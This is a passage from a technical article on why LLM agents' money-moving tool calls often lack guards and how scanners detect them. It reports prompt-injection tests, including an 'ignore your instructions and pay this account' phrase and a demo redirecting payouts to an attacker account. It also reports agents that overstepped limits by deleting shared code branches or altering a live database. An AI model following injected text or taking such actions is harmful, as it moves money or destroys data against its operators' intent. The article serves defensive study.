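4. Idempotency: the application, not the model, has to have supplied a key. Without one, ScopeGate refuses.
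5. Default deny: only a call that has passed every stage runs. Any error in the checking code counts as a refusal.

In Mellafe Zuvic's own limited tests, ScopeGate refused every unauthorised call and allowed the legitimate ones.

Suppose the model requests a refund of 400 dollars to the original card on order 1001, for which the customer paid only 40 dollars, perhaps because it misplaced a decimal point. ScopeGate allows the call because the policy lists the tool and the destination, the amount is below the 500-dollar limit, and the application has supplied an idempotency key. The published procedure compares arguments with fixed lists and limits, and checks the context only for that key, so it never reads the order record.

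The shop could stop the 400-dollar refund without changing ScopeGate by loading a new policy for each conversation, with a ceiling of 40 dollars taken from the order record. But Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation to prevent tampering, so the ceiling would still be 40 dollars after the customer had received her refund, and a second refund with a new key would pass.

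The missing check is that the amount must be no more than the sum paid less the sum already refunded:

```python
def within_balance(order, amount):
    return 0 < amount <= order["paid"] - order["refunded"]
```

For the 400-dollar request, the limit is 40 − 0 = 40 dollars, so the check rejects it. After a correct 40-dollar refund, the limit is 40 − 40 = 0, and the check rejects any further refund. If she first gets 8 dollars back for one item, 32 dollars remain. A loop of 200 refunds on this order can now pay out at most 40 dollars in total, not 8,000. The function also rejects NaN, because it accepts only amounts it can confirm are in range.

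If two refund calls run at the same moment, `within_balance` could read a balance of 40 dollars for both, so the code has to check the balance and record the new refund in one indivisible step before it contacts the payment service. The model also chooses the order number. If it picks another customer's order by mistake, a 40-dollar refund may still be within that order's balance, so a separate check has to confirm that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in.

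Checks against records are practical. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes retail rules that depend on each order's state, and the median decision took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. These checks belong in code even if a second model reviews each call. In *Think Before You Act*, the reviewer model was worst at questions involving arithmetic or dates, such as baggage allowances and hours since booking, so those questions were given to code.

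Such code can also be too strict. The designers' first version flagged 11.3 per cent of the correct calls on airline tasks they had set aside for testing. One round of corrections reduced that to 1.4 per cent.

### Things that look like guards

An instruction in the prompt can't block a call. Yu and colleagues measured how often a fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters, followed an airline's policy in its prompt. In simulated customer conversations, 66.3 per cent of the model's calls that changed something broke the policy. The figure falls to 36.8 per cent under a looser reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm. Larger models may do better, but neither rate would be acceptable for refunds. Prompt-only rules are common. Of the constraints that Weng and colleagues found in the prompts of 40 popular open-source agents, 67 per cent were only requests to the model.

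A type check can run on every path, before the effect, and can stop the call. But it fails the condition about facts as a guard against wrong amounts, because the only information it has about the right amount is the number the model supplied.

A retry limit caps the number of times a program tries a failed request, but it doesn't check the first attempt. If a wrong refund succeeds on the first try, the limit has no effect. It may not prevent repeated refunds either. With a limit of three attempts, a 40-dollar refund can cost the shop 120 dollars if each attempt pays out and then times out. If the model makes a new tool call, the count may start again from zero.

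Some tools have an argument such as `confirmed`, which the model is supposed to set to true after the customer or an employee has agreed. The function refuses to run if the value is false, and this check can be mistaken for a guard in the source code. A model that has misread the conversation or is following injected text can still set the value to true itself. The check is a guard only if the application records the approval directly from the person's click or reply and the function reads that record.

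A log entry can't block a call, even if it runs on every path before the effect and provides useful evidence when something goes wrong. Frameworks often let developers attach a callback, a function that runs whenever the agent uses a tool. Mellafe Zuvic found that in LangChain, a widely used framework, callbacks let developers observe calls but aren't guaranteed to be able to block them. A balance check in a callback may therefore record that the balance is too low without stopping the call.

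A check after the effect, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with orders, can find the 400-dollar refund but can't prevent it. However, a check that runs after `session.delete(row)` but before `session.commit()` is still in time, because the program can roll the deletion back. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly leaves time to undo the deletion of a database. A refund has no such period unless the shop holds it in a queue before sending it to the payment service.

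### Three meanings of "unguarded"

The claim that a call to `issue_refund` is unguarded may mean one of three things, each needing different evidence: no guard is visible near the call, no guard exists anywhere on the code path, or a guard exists but is inadequate.

A scanner can provide evidence that no guard is visible nearby, although scanners differ in what they recognise as a guard and how much surrounding code they search. The shop's first version of `issue_refund` had no visible guard nearby. The shop might still be safe, because the payment company could reject any refund larger than the original charge.

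To show that no guard exists, someone has to check every step from the model's output to the movement of money, including the dispatcher, the `payments` library and the payment company's server. The shop may not have all of that code. If the payment company offers a test mode that behaves like the live service, the shop can still request a 400-dollar refund on a 40-dollar test order and see whether it is rejected.

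An inadequate guard is harder to detect because the code doesn't show what the guard should require. Weng and colleagues tried to solve this with three LLM agents. The first listed the constraints that each call to a model needed, based on a description of the call's purpose and without seeing the code. The second listed the constraints that the code imposed, and the third compared the lists. Human reviewers checked every step.

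Of the 496 places where the programs called a model, 82 per cent had checks both before and after the call, but 63 per cent of the needed constraints were unmet. Only 5.3 per cent of the places met all the constraints they needed. These figures depend on how strict the lists of needed constraints were, and they cover every use of a model's output, not only tool calls with side effects. Running the programs gave firmer evidence. The researchers identified 60 distinct ways a missing constraint could contribute to an attack. In these tests, 38 of them worked, and a small change to the code stopped all 38.

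One of the programs, Codewhale, has an inadequate guard. It runs part of the model's reply as Python code without asking for approval. It first checks whether the reply contains code to run, but not whether anyone has approved running it. The documentation describes the feature as sandboxed, but the researchers found no sandbox.

A guard that gives the same answer every time can be inadequate too. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based guard, states that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces a wrong decision. If the shop installed ScopeGate with its 500-dollar ceiling, a scanner could correctly report a guard on the path to `payments.refund`, but that guard would still allow the 400-dollar refund on a 40-dollar order.

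## Why the checks are often missing

One line of code can stop a 400-dollar refund on a 40-dollar order, so it isn't obvious why a developer would leave it out. Direct evidence supports two explanations. Agent frameworks run tool calls without approval unless a developer changes a setting, and people who have to approve many actions stop reading them. Other explanations are plausible but rest on reasoning, indirect evidence and single cases. For example, a check may exist in an old web form but never have been copied to the agent's tool. Nobody appears to have counted how many missing checks each cause accounts for.

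### Frameworks run the call by default

Many developers take their dispatcher from a framework, a library that supplies the loop around the model. Mellafe Zuvic read the source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another popular framework), and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents tools for Stripe payments. He recorded the exact version of each so that others could repeat the work. He looked for code that checks the argument values before the tool runs and blocks the call if the check is inconclusive.

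In LangChain, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and an input. The framework looks up the name in a table, usually validates the shape of the input, and runs the function. LangGraph follows much the same steps, which are essentially those of the shop's `dispatch` function. A developer can add middleware (code that runs between the framework's steps) to ask a person for approval, but it isn't included by default.

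LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow checks that the requested tool exists, then passes the model's arguments to it. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives a "not found" result, and the framework doesn't treat the request as a security event. A call waits for a person only if the tool's author wrote that into the tool.

A developer using the Stripe toolkit can list the actions that the agent may take and give it a restricted key that works only for certain kinds of request. Within those limits, the public code forwards the amount, currency and customer as the model supplied them. Mellafe Zuvic's audit doesn't cover any further checks that Stripe's own servers may make.

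He also built a demonstration in LangChain with two tools, one for refunds and one for changing the account that receives a simulated merchant's payouts. Instead of a live model, he used a fixed output containing a call to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal dispatcher ran the call, and the account changed. ScopeGate, his own guard, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the merchant's list. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex's default path.

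The fixed output makes the demonstration repeatable but can't show how often a model would request such a change. The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher who is promoting his own remedy, and it covers particular versions of code that changes often. He describes the gap as a documented design choice that leaves authorization to whoever assembles the agent, and he doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any product. Yuan and colleagues go further and claim that most agent software forwards tool calls with little or no checking, but they don't give a count.

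Six other frameworks have a built-in way to hold a call until a person approves it, but it is off until a developer turns it on. The table draws on OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, Google's *Tool*, Agno's *User Confirmation*, Mistral's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, the Strands Agents documentation and, for Microsoft's framework, Mintlify's *Tools API Reference*.

| Framework | What the developer has to do | What then needs approval |
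|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Set `needsApproval` on a tool (`needs_approval` in Python) | That tool |
| Google Agent Development Kit | Set `require_confirmation` on a tool, or write the step by hand in TypeScript | That tool |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Wrap the function, or change `approval_mode` from its default, `never_require` | That tool |
| Agno | Mark a tool with `requires_confirmation=True` | That tool |
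| Mistral | Name the tools in a `requires_confirmation` list | The tools on the list |
| Strands Agents | Add an approval handler to the agent | Every tool that the developer hasn't exempted |

In Google's kit, one argument would make the shop's refund tool wait:

```python
FunctionTool(issue_refund)                             # runs at once
FunctionTool(issue_refund, require_confirmation=True)  # waits for a person
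```

Approval can also depend on the arguments. Google's *FunctionTool* gives an example that requires approval only when the amount is above 1,000. In the shop, that rule would hold the 4,000-dollar refund and let the 400-dollar one through. OpenAI lets a developer write a function that determines whether each call needs approval.

Turning on the approval setting doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the call. The sample in OpenAI's guide marks a `cancel_order` tool as needing approval, but when the call pauses, the code prints "Approval required" and then approves it without asking anyone. The sample is only meant to show the mechanism, and the guide explains that the application has to approve or reject each pending call. But if a developer copied the sample unchanged, the application would automatically approve every call that paused for approval.

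The frameworks' maintainers have reasonable grounds for leaving out these checks. They don't know whether a tool will fetch the weather or pay out money, and a framework that asked for approval of every weather lookup would be too tedious to use. They also can't write the balance check, because they don't have the shop's order records. ScopeGate, too, needs a policy from the people who run the agent. But a framework could make developers decide, by refusing to register a tool until they have marked it as safe to run or as needing approval.

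The audit and the documentation establish what the defaults are. They don't establish how many developers keep them for tools that move money.

### Checks that stayed in the interface

When a developer lets a model call an existing function, any check enforced only in the user interface no longer applies, so Guarnelli argues that the check must be in the code next to the action. The deletion of PocketOS's database fits this account, because Railway's 48-hour delay applied in its dashboard but not in the API that the agent used.

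One case can't show how common the pattern is, and Guarnelli doesn't report how many of the functions he scanned came from older applications. Some of his code came from frameworks built for agents from the start, so many of those functions probably never had a form.

The problem may be smaller than his argument suggests. Anyone can send a request to a web server without using the form, so careful programmers already repeat the important checks on the server, where they can also cover an agent. The loss is greatest for protections that depended on a person, such as a confirmation page, because no server code did the same job.

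### Each party can expect another to check

At least four parties could add the refund check: the framework's maintainers, the author of the refund tool, the developer who assembles the agent, and the operators of any gateway for the company's outgoing requests. Suppose the shop's payments team wrote `issue_refund` for employees and expected the caller to check the order first. The agent's developer expects a function from the payments team to be safe to call. The gateway's operators let through any request with a valid key. Each has made a defensible assumption, but nobody has checked the order, so the 400-dollar refund goes out.

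A developer could easily misjudge what a framework's checks cover. OpenAI's SDK, for example, has automatic checks on a run, called "guardrails". According to OpenAI's guide, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the functions a developer has attached them to. If the shop's first agent hands refund requests to a second one, an input guardrail on the first doesn't check the second agent's calls. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. It also warns that applications built on the SDK don't automatically inherit Auto-review, the approval check in its coding agent, Codex.

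Markus Eisele describes such a gap in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*. He wanted a coding agent to edit Java source files but not the application's configuration, so he attached a check to a tool called `write_file`. The agent made its edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, and the check never ran. The edits were harmless and he had asked for them, so he discovered the gap only by reading the list of tool calls. He then extended the check to four editing tools, but it blocked a permitted edit because the arguments weren't in the documented location. After he fixed that, shell commands could still change files without being checked.

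Eisele wrote both the policy and the check himself, in a small test project, and still didn't know which tool the agent would choose. A company that splits this work among several teams has more chances to make the same mistake. But when several parties are involved, each may add its own checks, and one well-placed gateway can protect tools whose authors added none. The documentation shows that framework makers leave the work to developers, but it is unknown how often two teams then each leave it to the other.

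### Rules that nobody has written down

Code can only enforce a rule that someone has stated. The shop's employees may know to refund a regular customer after 35 days, although the website promises 30, or not to ask for a photo of a broken lamp that cost under 20 dollars. They apply such rules without writing them down. Somebody has to decide what the rules are before a developer can turn them into checks, and even in Google's one-line example, someone has to choose the 1,000.

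In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how independently they let the agents work in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 per cent. This is some indirect evidence that the field lacks settled rules about which work needs supervision, because such rules should make the activity matter more. But the respondents had different employers, so some of the variation may come from differences in company rules. Wu and colleagues also point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session, which makes it harder to treat each activity differently.

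Anthropic ran into the problem when it built a classifier, a second model that reviews the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words gave permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) hasn't said whether the agent may overwrite the project's shared history, and a check in ordinary code would need to know that too.

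This explanation works for the customer who wanted 8 dollars and received 40, since deciding what she is owed takes judgement. It doesn't work for the 400-dollar refund, because every shop already knows that it shouldn't refund more than the customer paid.

### The cost of asking

Where there is no written rule, a person can decide each case, but that takes time. If a shop issues 200 refunds a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, an employee spends 100 minutes approving them. A developer can avoid complaints about the time this takes by leaving approval off, and a user can often turn it off.

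Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, compared with 93 per cent in the company's earlier post. It also reports that 62 per cent of users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. If frameworks required approval by default, many developers might therefore turn it off.

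Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that people are careless than an approval rate of 97 per cent, because most of the commands people approve are probably safe. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

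The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, these factors probably don't fully explain the low refusal rate. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do refuse when they can see what they are agreeing to.

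Wu and colleagues surveyed people about the same habit in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Sixty-four per cent said they did so often for at least one kind. The share for each kind was lower, ranging from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't show similar care with its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 per cent compared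 with 43 per cent). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are self-reports from volunteers recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished too quickly. They also caution that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. The survey shows that the habit is widespread among these developers, but does not show how much harm it does.

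Reports of actual damage partly explain why checks are missing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains. People write such reports only when something has gone wrong, so the counts can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

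For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired. They also summarise a separate experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did, yet people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

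Agents can ask for approval less often if their commands run freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent, but adds that it works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask for approval of hard-to-read commands dozens or hundreds of times a day. A shop could require approval only for refunds above 100 dollars and show the employee the order beside the amount. They would then see fewer prompts, and each would be much easier to judge.

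Fatigue explains why people skip human approval, but not why they omit automatic checks that need no human input, such as a balance check. Speed isn't a good reason to omit them either. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for their AEGIS guard, while a model typically takes a second or more to respond. False alarms are a bigger drawback. AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that contained a legitimate "or".

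### Relying on the model to refuse

A developer who has seen a model refuse suspicious requests may decide that the model doesn't need a guard. How reasonable that is depends heavily on the model. In Mellafe Zuvic's sandbox tests, the cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for the flagships. Rates varied widely within both groups, and two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air, attempted the action every time.

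Mellafe Zuvic's paired tests suggest how a developer could come to trust a model too much. Each model faced two injections: a crude one that simply asked for the forbidden action, and one that presented the action as a step in the user's task. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, never attempted the action after the crude injection but did in 57 per cent of trials with the second. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3 to 46 per cent. A developer who tried only "ignore your instructions and pay this account" would have concluded that both models were nearly safe. For Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the rate in Spanish instead fell from 24 to 4 per cent, though Mellafe Zuvic suspects that problems with the format of its tool calls may have affected the result.

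Newer models do better in a later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which used model versions available in July 2026. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. An average of 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no additional safeguards, and none succeeded with the classifier switched on. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 19.03 per cent with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. Anthropic paid for this comparison, which favours its own models, and notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The attacks also differ from Mellafe Zuvic's, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable as a measure of progress.

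If the figures for the Claude models hold up elsewhere, trusting the best models to resist injected text is much safer than it used to be. But the shop may choose a cheaper model, and an attacker can send many emails. A model can also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change a live database. The company attributes both incidents to an overeager model. The model had chosen these actions as a way to help, so it had no reason to refuse them.

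Whether developers really omit checks for this reason is harder to establish. The closest measurement comes from Weng and colleagues, who found that two-thirds of the constraints in agents' prompts were only requests to the model. Somebody had thought of those rules and written them where only the model could apply them, which looks like reliance on the model. But some of the rules may have been impossible to check in code, and the researchers counted constraints, not developers' reasons.

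### Guards in other places

All these explanations assume that the checks really are missing. Guarnelli, whose scanner looks for them, doubts that they usually are. Almost none of the functions with side effects in OpenAI's framework packages had any of the checks he looks for, but he doesn't blame carelessness. He argues that guards mostly sit where a source code scanner doesn't look: in middleware, in a gateway, or in the running system that developers are expected to set up.

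Checks on a tool can sit outside its code. In Strands Agents, a single handler on the agent can cover every tool, so a scanner that read only the code of `issue_refund` would miss it. Stripe's restricted keys are account settings, so they don't appear in the tool's code either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53 per cent of developers restricted what their agents could access and 63 per cent required approval or warnings before risky actions. If those developers described their settings correctly, many agents have some protection outside their tools' code.

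The argument is strongest for frameworks, whose maintainers leave room for a guard that each application is supposed to add. A missing guard in the framework is therefore little evidence that the finished agent lacks one. The argument is weaker for a finished application, where there may be no later stage for adding a guard. Guarnelli hasn't counted how many of the calls his scanner flagged have a guard elsewhere in the running system, so his explanation, like most of the alternatives, isn't backed by measurements.

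A guard elsewhere may also be too coarse. Account permissions usually determine which kinds of request an agent can make. If the shop's key allows refunds on order 1001, the agent can refund the full 40 dollars to a customer who asked for 8.

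## Finding calls with no visible guard in source code

A scanner can report only that a call has no visible guard, meaning it found none in the code it examined. Even that can be wrong, because a simple search can overlook a real guard or accept a useless one.

### The basic scan

The shop's original `issue_refund` passes the model's three arguments straight to `payments.refund`. A scan of that code takes six steps:

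1. Parse the files. A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code that separates function calls from comments and other text.
2. Find the functions registered as tools. In the shop, these are the three functions in the `TOOLS` table.
3. Match the calls inside each tool against a catalogue of effects. `issue_refund` contains a call to `refund` on something named `payments`, and the catalogue lists `payments.refund` as moving money.
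4. Resolve names and imports. The line `import payments` at the top of the file confirms that `payments` is the payment library and not, say, a list of past payments.
5. Search for guards. `issue_refund` contains no condition, limit or request for approval.
6. Give a verdict. The function has an effect and no visible guard, so the scanner reports its file and line number.

The line that moves the money has this syntax tree:

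```text
Return
  Call
    function:   refund, on the object payments
    arguments:  order_id, amount, destination
```

A plain text search for "refund" would find the same line, along with every comment and customer reply that contains the word. Scanners that use a syntax tree can still produce false matches like these if they also match descriptive text. An earlier release of *kiff-scan* produced about 40 false findings in Amazon's collection of MCP servers because words in the descriptions of read-only tools matched the scanner's catalogue.

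Names need resolving because a developer can rename a function while importing it:

```python
from payments import refund as pay_back

def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    return pay_back(order_id, amount, destination)
```

The code does what it did before, but a scanner that looks for `payments.refund` inside the function finds nothing. To catch the call, the scanner has to record from the import line that `pay_back` means `payments.refund`. Guarnelli cites aliases and calls buried in helper functions as reasons to search a syntax tree instead of plain text. A tree makes it possible to handle them, but the scanner still needs code to do so. Version 0.2.0 of his Python scanner, *diplomat-agent*, didn't resolve import aliases or follow calls across files, according to its list of limitations.

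### Paths that avoid the guard

The scan should find every unguarded effect. An effect is unguarded if at least one path from a tool's entry reaches it without passing a guard. The entry is the point where the model's request arrives, and a path is an order in which the program's statements can run.

A control-flow graph is a map of those orders. Each statement is a point on the map, with arrows to the statements that can run next. Most statements have one outgoing arrow, while an `if` has two. Suppose the shop checks the balance only for refunds above 100 dollars:

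```text
start --> amount > 100? --yes--> within balance? --yes--> refund
                |                       |
                |                       +---------no----> refuse
                |
                +------no-------------------------------> refund
```

The lower path reaches the refund without the balance check, so the refund is unguarded.

In compiler terminology, statement A dominates statement B if every path from the start to B goes through A. The balance check here does not dominate the refund. If it did, no refund could happen without the check running first.

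Testing for dominance alone can give the wrong answer in two ways. A check can run on every path to a call but have no effect because the code ignores its result. A call can also be guarded when no single check dominates it. For example, a function might have one branch for card refunds and another for store credit, each with its own check. Neither check dominates a payment made after the branches rejoin, but every path to the payment passes through one of them.

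A better test removes the arrows that the program can follow only when a guard passes, then checks whether any route to the effect remains. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from "within balance?" to the refund. The lower path still reaches the refund, so the scanner reports it. If every path to the refund went through the check, removing the arrow would leave no route, and the scanner would count the refund as guarded. When the program ignores a check's result, there is no such arrow to remove, so the scanner doesn't count that check as a guard.

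This test is fast even though the number of paths can double with each `if`. A function with ten `if` statements in a row can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, but a search of the graph needs to visit each statement only once. The search can flag a call that is actually safe, because some paths in the graph can never happen. If the code tests `amount > 100` twice without changing the amount, no run can take the "yes" branch the first time and the "no" branch the second.

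A much simpler search looks only for the name of a guard anywhere in the function that contains the effect. A match shows that a programmer wrote a check, but not that the check runs before the effect, runs every time or can stop it.

### Six versions of the refund tool

Suppose the shop adds the `within_balance` function, which compares a refund with the remaining balance (the amount paid minus earlier refunds). The customer has paid 40 dollars for order 1001 and has had no refunds. In each version below, the shop wants to stop any refund larger than the remaining balance. `Refused` is an error that ends the function.

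The correct version checks before the effect:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    order = ORDERS[order_id]
    if not within_balance(order, amount):
        raise Refused
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

In the next version, a developer has decided that small refunds don't need a check. This is the code in the diagram:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
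    order = ORDERS[order_id]
    if amount > 100:
        if not within_balance(order, amount):
            raise Refused
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

It stops a 400-dollar refund on the 40-dollar order but lets through one of 80 dollars.

A developer can also call the check and forget to use the answer:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
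    order = ORDERS[order_id]
    within_balance(order, amount)
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

`within_balance` returns false for the 400-dollar refund, and the next line pays it anyway.

Another developer moves the check into a helper so that several tools can share it:

```python
def require_balance(order_id, amount):
    if not within_balance(ORDERS[order_id], amount):
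        raise Refused

def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    require_balance(order_id, amount)
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
```

This works, because the error raised in the helper also ends `issue_refund`.

The shop could instead leave `issue_refund` as it was originally and put the check in middleware, here a step in the dispatcher:

```python
def dispatch(call):
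    tool = TOOLS[call["name"]]
    check_shape(tool, call["arguments"])
    if call["name"] == "issue_refund":
        require_balance(call["arguments"]["order_id"],
                        call["arguments"]["amount"])
    return tool(**call["arguments"])
```

This also works, provided that all of the model's calls go through `dispatch`.

Finally, the check can come too late:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
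    order = ORDERS[order_id]
    receipt = payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)
    if not within_balance(order, amount):
        raise Refused
    return receipt
```

The model receives an error, but the customer already has the money. The error might even lead the model to try again.

The table compares three searches, all configured to treat `payments.refund` as an effect and `within_balance` as a guard. The same-function search looks for the guard's name anywhere in `issue_refund`. The path-aware search applies the arrow test to only that function. The last search applies the arrow test and also examines the functions that `issue_refund` calls.

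| Where the check is | Correct answer | Same-function search | Path-aware search | Path-aware, follows calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | Guarded | Guarded | Guarded | Guarded |
| On one branch only | Unguarded | Guarded (wrong) | Unguarded | Unguarded |
| Before the effect, result ignored | Unguarded | Guarded (wrong) | Unguarded | Unguarded |
| In a helper | Guarded | Unguarded (wrong) | Unguarded (wrong) | Guarded |
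| In middleware | Guarded | Unguarded (wrong) | Unguarded (wrong) | Unguarded (wrong) |
| After the effect | Unguarded | Guarded (wrong) | Unguarded | Unguarded |

The same-function search is right on one of the six versions. These are test cases picked to show how the searches differ, and most checks that programmers write probably do come before the effect, so the result doesn't estimate the search's accuracy on real code. But the errors do show that the number of unguarded calls it reports could be too high or too low, because it accepts three checks that don't work and misses two that do.

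The ignored result and the helper are hard to tell apart because in both versions, `issue_refund` has a bare call to a checking function on the line before the refund. When the check fails, `require_balance` raises an error but `within_balance` only returns false, so a scanner has to analyze the body of each function to determine which call can stop the refund.

All three searches miss checks in middleware because they start at the first line of `issue_refund`, after the check has run. A scanner could start at `dispatch` instead, but the function's name doesn't appear in the line `tool(**call["arguments"])`, so the scanner would have to work out from the `TOOLS` table that `tool` can be `issue_refund`. That is feasible in the shop's short program but much harder in a framework that fills its table while running.

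*kiff-scan* falls between these searches. It follows calls within a file for up to four steps and reports a guard after the effect as too late. But it relies on line order rather than a control-flow graph, and it recognises guards by name. Its developers acknowledge that it accepts a check inside `if not force:`, which a caller can skip, and an `authorize()` function that always returns true. If the shop added its own function names to the list of guards, *kiff-scan* would therefore accept the check that runs on only one branch and probably the one whose result is ignored.

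### How the diplomat scanners search

Guarnelli's two scanners, *diplomat-agent* for Python and *diplomat-agent-ts* for TypeScript, are the best-documented examples of the same-function search. The early Python version counts the following code as a guard:

| Kind of guard | Code that counts |
|---|---|
| Input validation | `Field(le=10000)`, `@validator`, an `if` that raises an error |
| Rate limit | `@rate_limit`, `@throttle` |
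| Authorization | `Depends()` or `Security()` from the web framework FastAPI |
| Confirmation | The words `confirm`, `approve` or `review` in the function body |
| Idempotency | `idempotency_key`, `get_or_create`, `ON CONFLICT` |
| Retry limit | `max_retries=`, `@retry` with a stopping rule |

These patterns find code that is often part of a guard, but they don't test what that code does. `Field(le=10000)` limits a number to 10,000, so it would allow the 400-dollar refund. FastAPI programmers use `Depends()` for authorization, but also to pass a database connection to a function. In a shop's code, `review` could easily refer to a product review.

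A search for the word `confirm` in a function body could count a tool's `confirmed` argument as a confirmation step, even though the model fills in that argument. One of Amazon's MCP servers has a `delete_user` tool with such an argument. *kiff-scan* lists `confirmed` among the inputs that the model controls and reports no guard on the path it examined.

According to Guarnelli, the Python scanner gives each function one of four verdicts: unguarded, partially guarded, guarded, or low risk (for functions that only read). *diplomat-agent-ts* has three verdicts. Guarnelli says `no_checks` means the scanner found no guard, `partial_checks` means at least one expected guard is missing, and `confirmed` means a developer has added the comment `checked:ok`. The comment records the developer's judgement, which the scanner doesn't verify.

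The "partially guarded" verdict depends on how many kinds of guard are present, regardless of which wrong calls they stop. The correct version of `issue_refund` would probably get this verdict, because it validates the amount but has no rate limit. A version with a rate limit but no balance check could get it too, even though it would pay out 400 dollars on the 40-dollar order.

Going by the patterns in the table, the early Python version would accept the correct check, the check on one branch and the check after the effect, since all three contain an `if` that raises an error. It would correctly find no guard in the version with the ignored result, but only because `within_balance` isn't a name it recognizes. It would also miss the checks in the helper and the middleware.

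Version 0.5.0 of *diplomat-agent* now looks beyond the function itself. It follows calls to other functions in the same package to a depth of two, which should be enough to find the check in `require_balance`. It doesn't follow calls to methods of classes or into other packages. According to the scanner's project pages, scanning CrewAI, an agent framework, takes about one second without this tracing and about 38 seconds with it. The TypeScript scanner, as Guarnelli describes it, still examines only the function itself and its immediate decorators, which are markers on the lines above a function that can change how it runs.

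### Tools and other functions

The basic scan looks for registered tools before it looks for effects, but the diplomat scanners skip the search for registered tools. Guarnelli writes that the Python scanner "visits every function definition". In his post on the TypeScript scanner, he defines a tool call as any call that matches one of the patterns. Neither description requires that a model be able to request the function.

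The shop's nightly script for retrying failed refunds would therefore count as a tool call, even if no model could start it. A finding like this may still deserve attention, but it isn't evidence of an unguarded tool call. Guarnelli's results are better understood as lists of functions with side effects in projects that contain agents.

Searching every function does help, because developers register tools in many ways. Frameworks often use a decorator such as `@tool`, but the shop puts its functions in an ordinary table. A scanner that looked only for decorators would find no tools in the shop's program and report no problems.

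Version 0.5.0 of *diplomat-agent* has a separate scan for MCP servers that does look for registered tools, but it has gaps. It recognises the decorator `@mcp.tool` but not `@tool` alone, which developers write when they import the decorator directly. If a server has one function that receives every call and chooses which tool to run, the scanner gives a warning but can't report on each tool separately.

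*kiff-scan* starts every scan from tools. Developers can add the names of their own decorators, and it also recognises some tools registered without a decorator. It ignores functions marked `@app.task` if the project doesn't import an agent framework, since those are usually ordinary background jobs. Because it starts from tools, it doesn't report the nightly script, but it misses any tool whose registration it doesn't recognise.

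### Four false matches

Finding side effects by name also produces mistakes. Guarnelli describes four from the development of *diplomat-agent-ts*.

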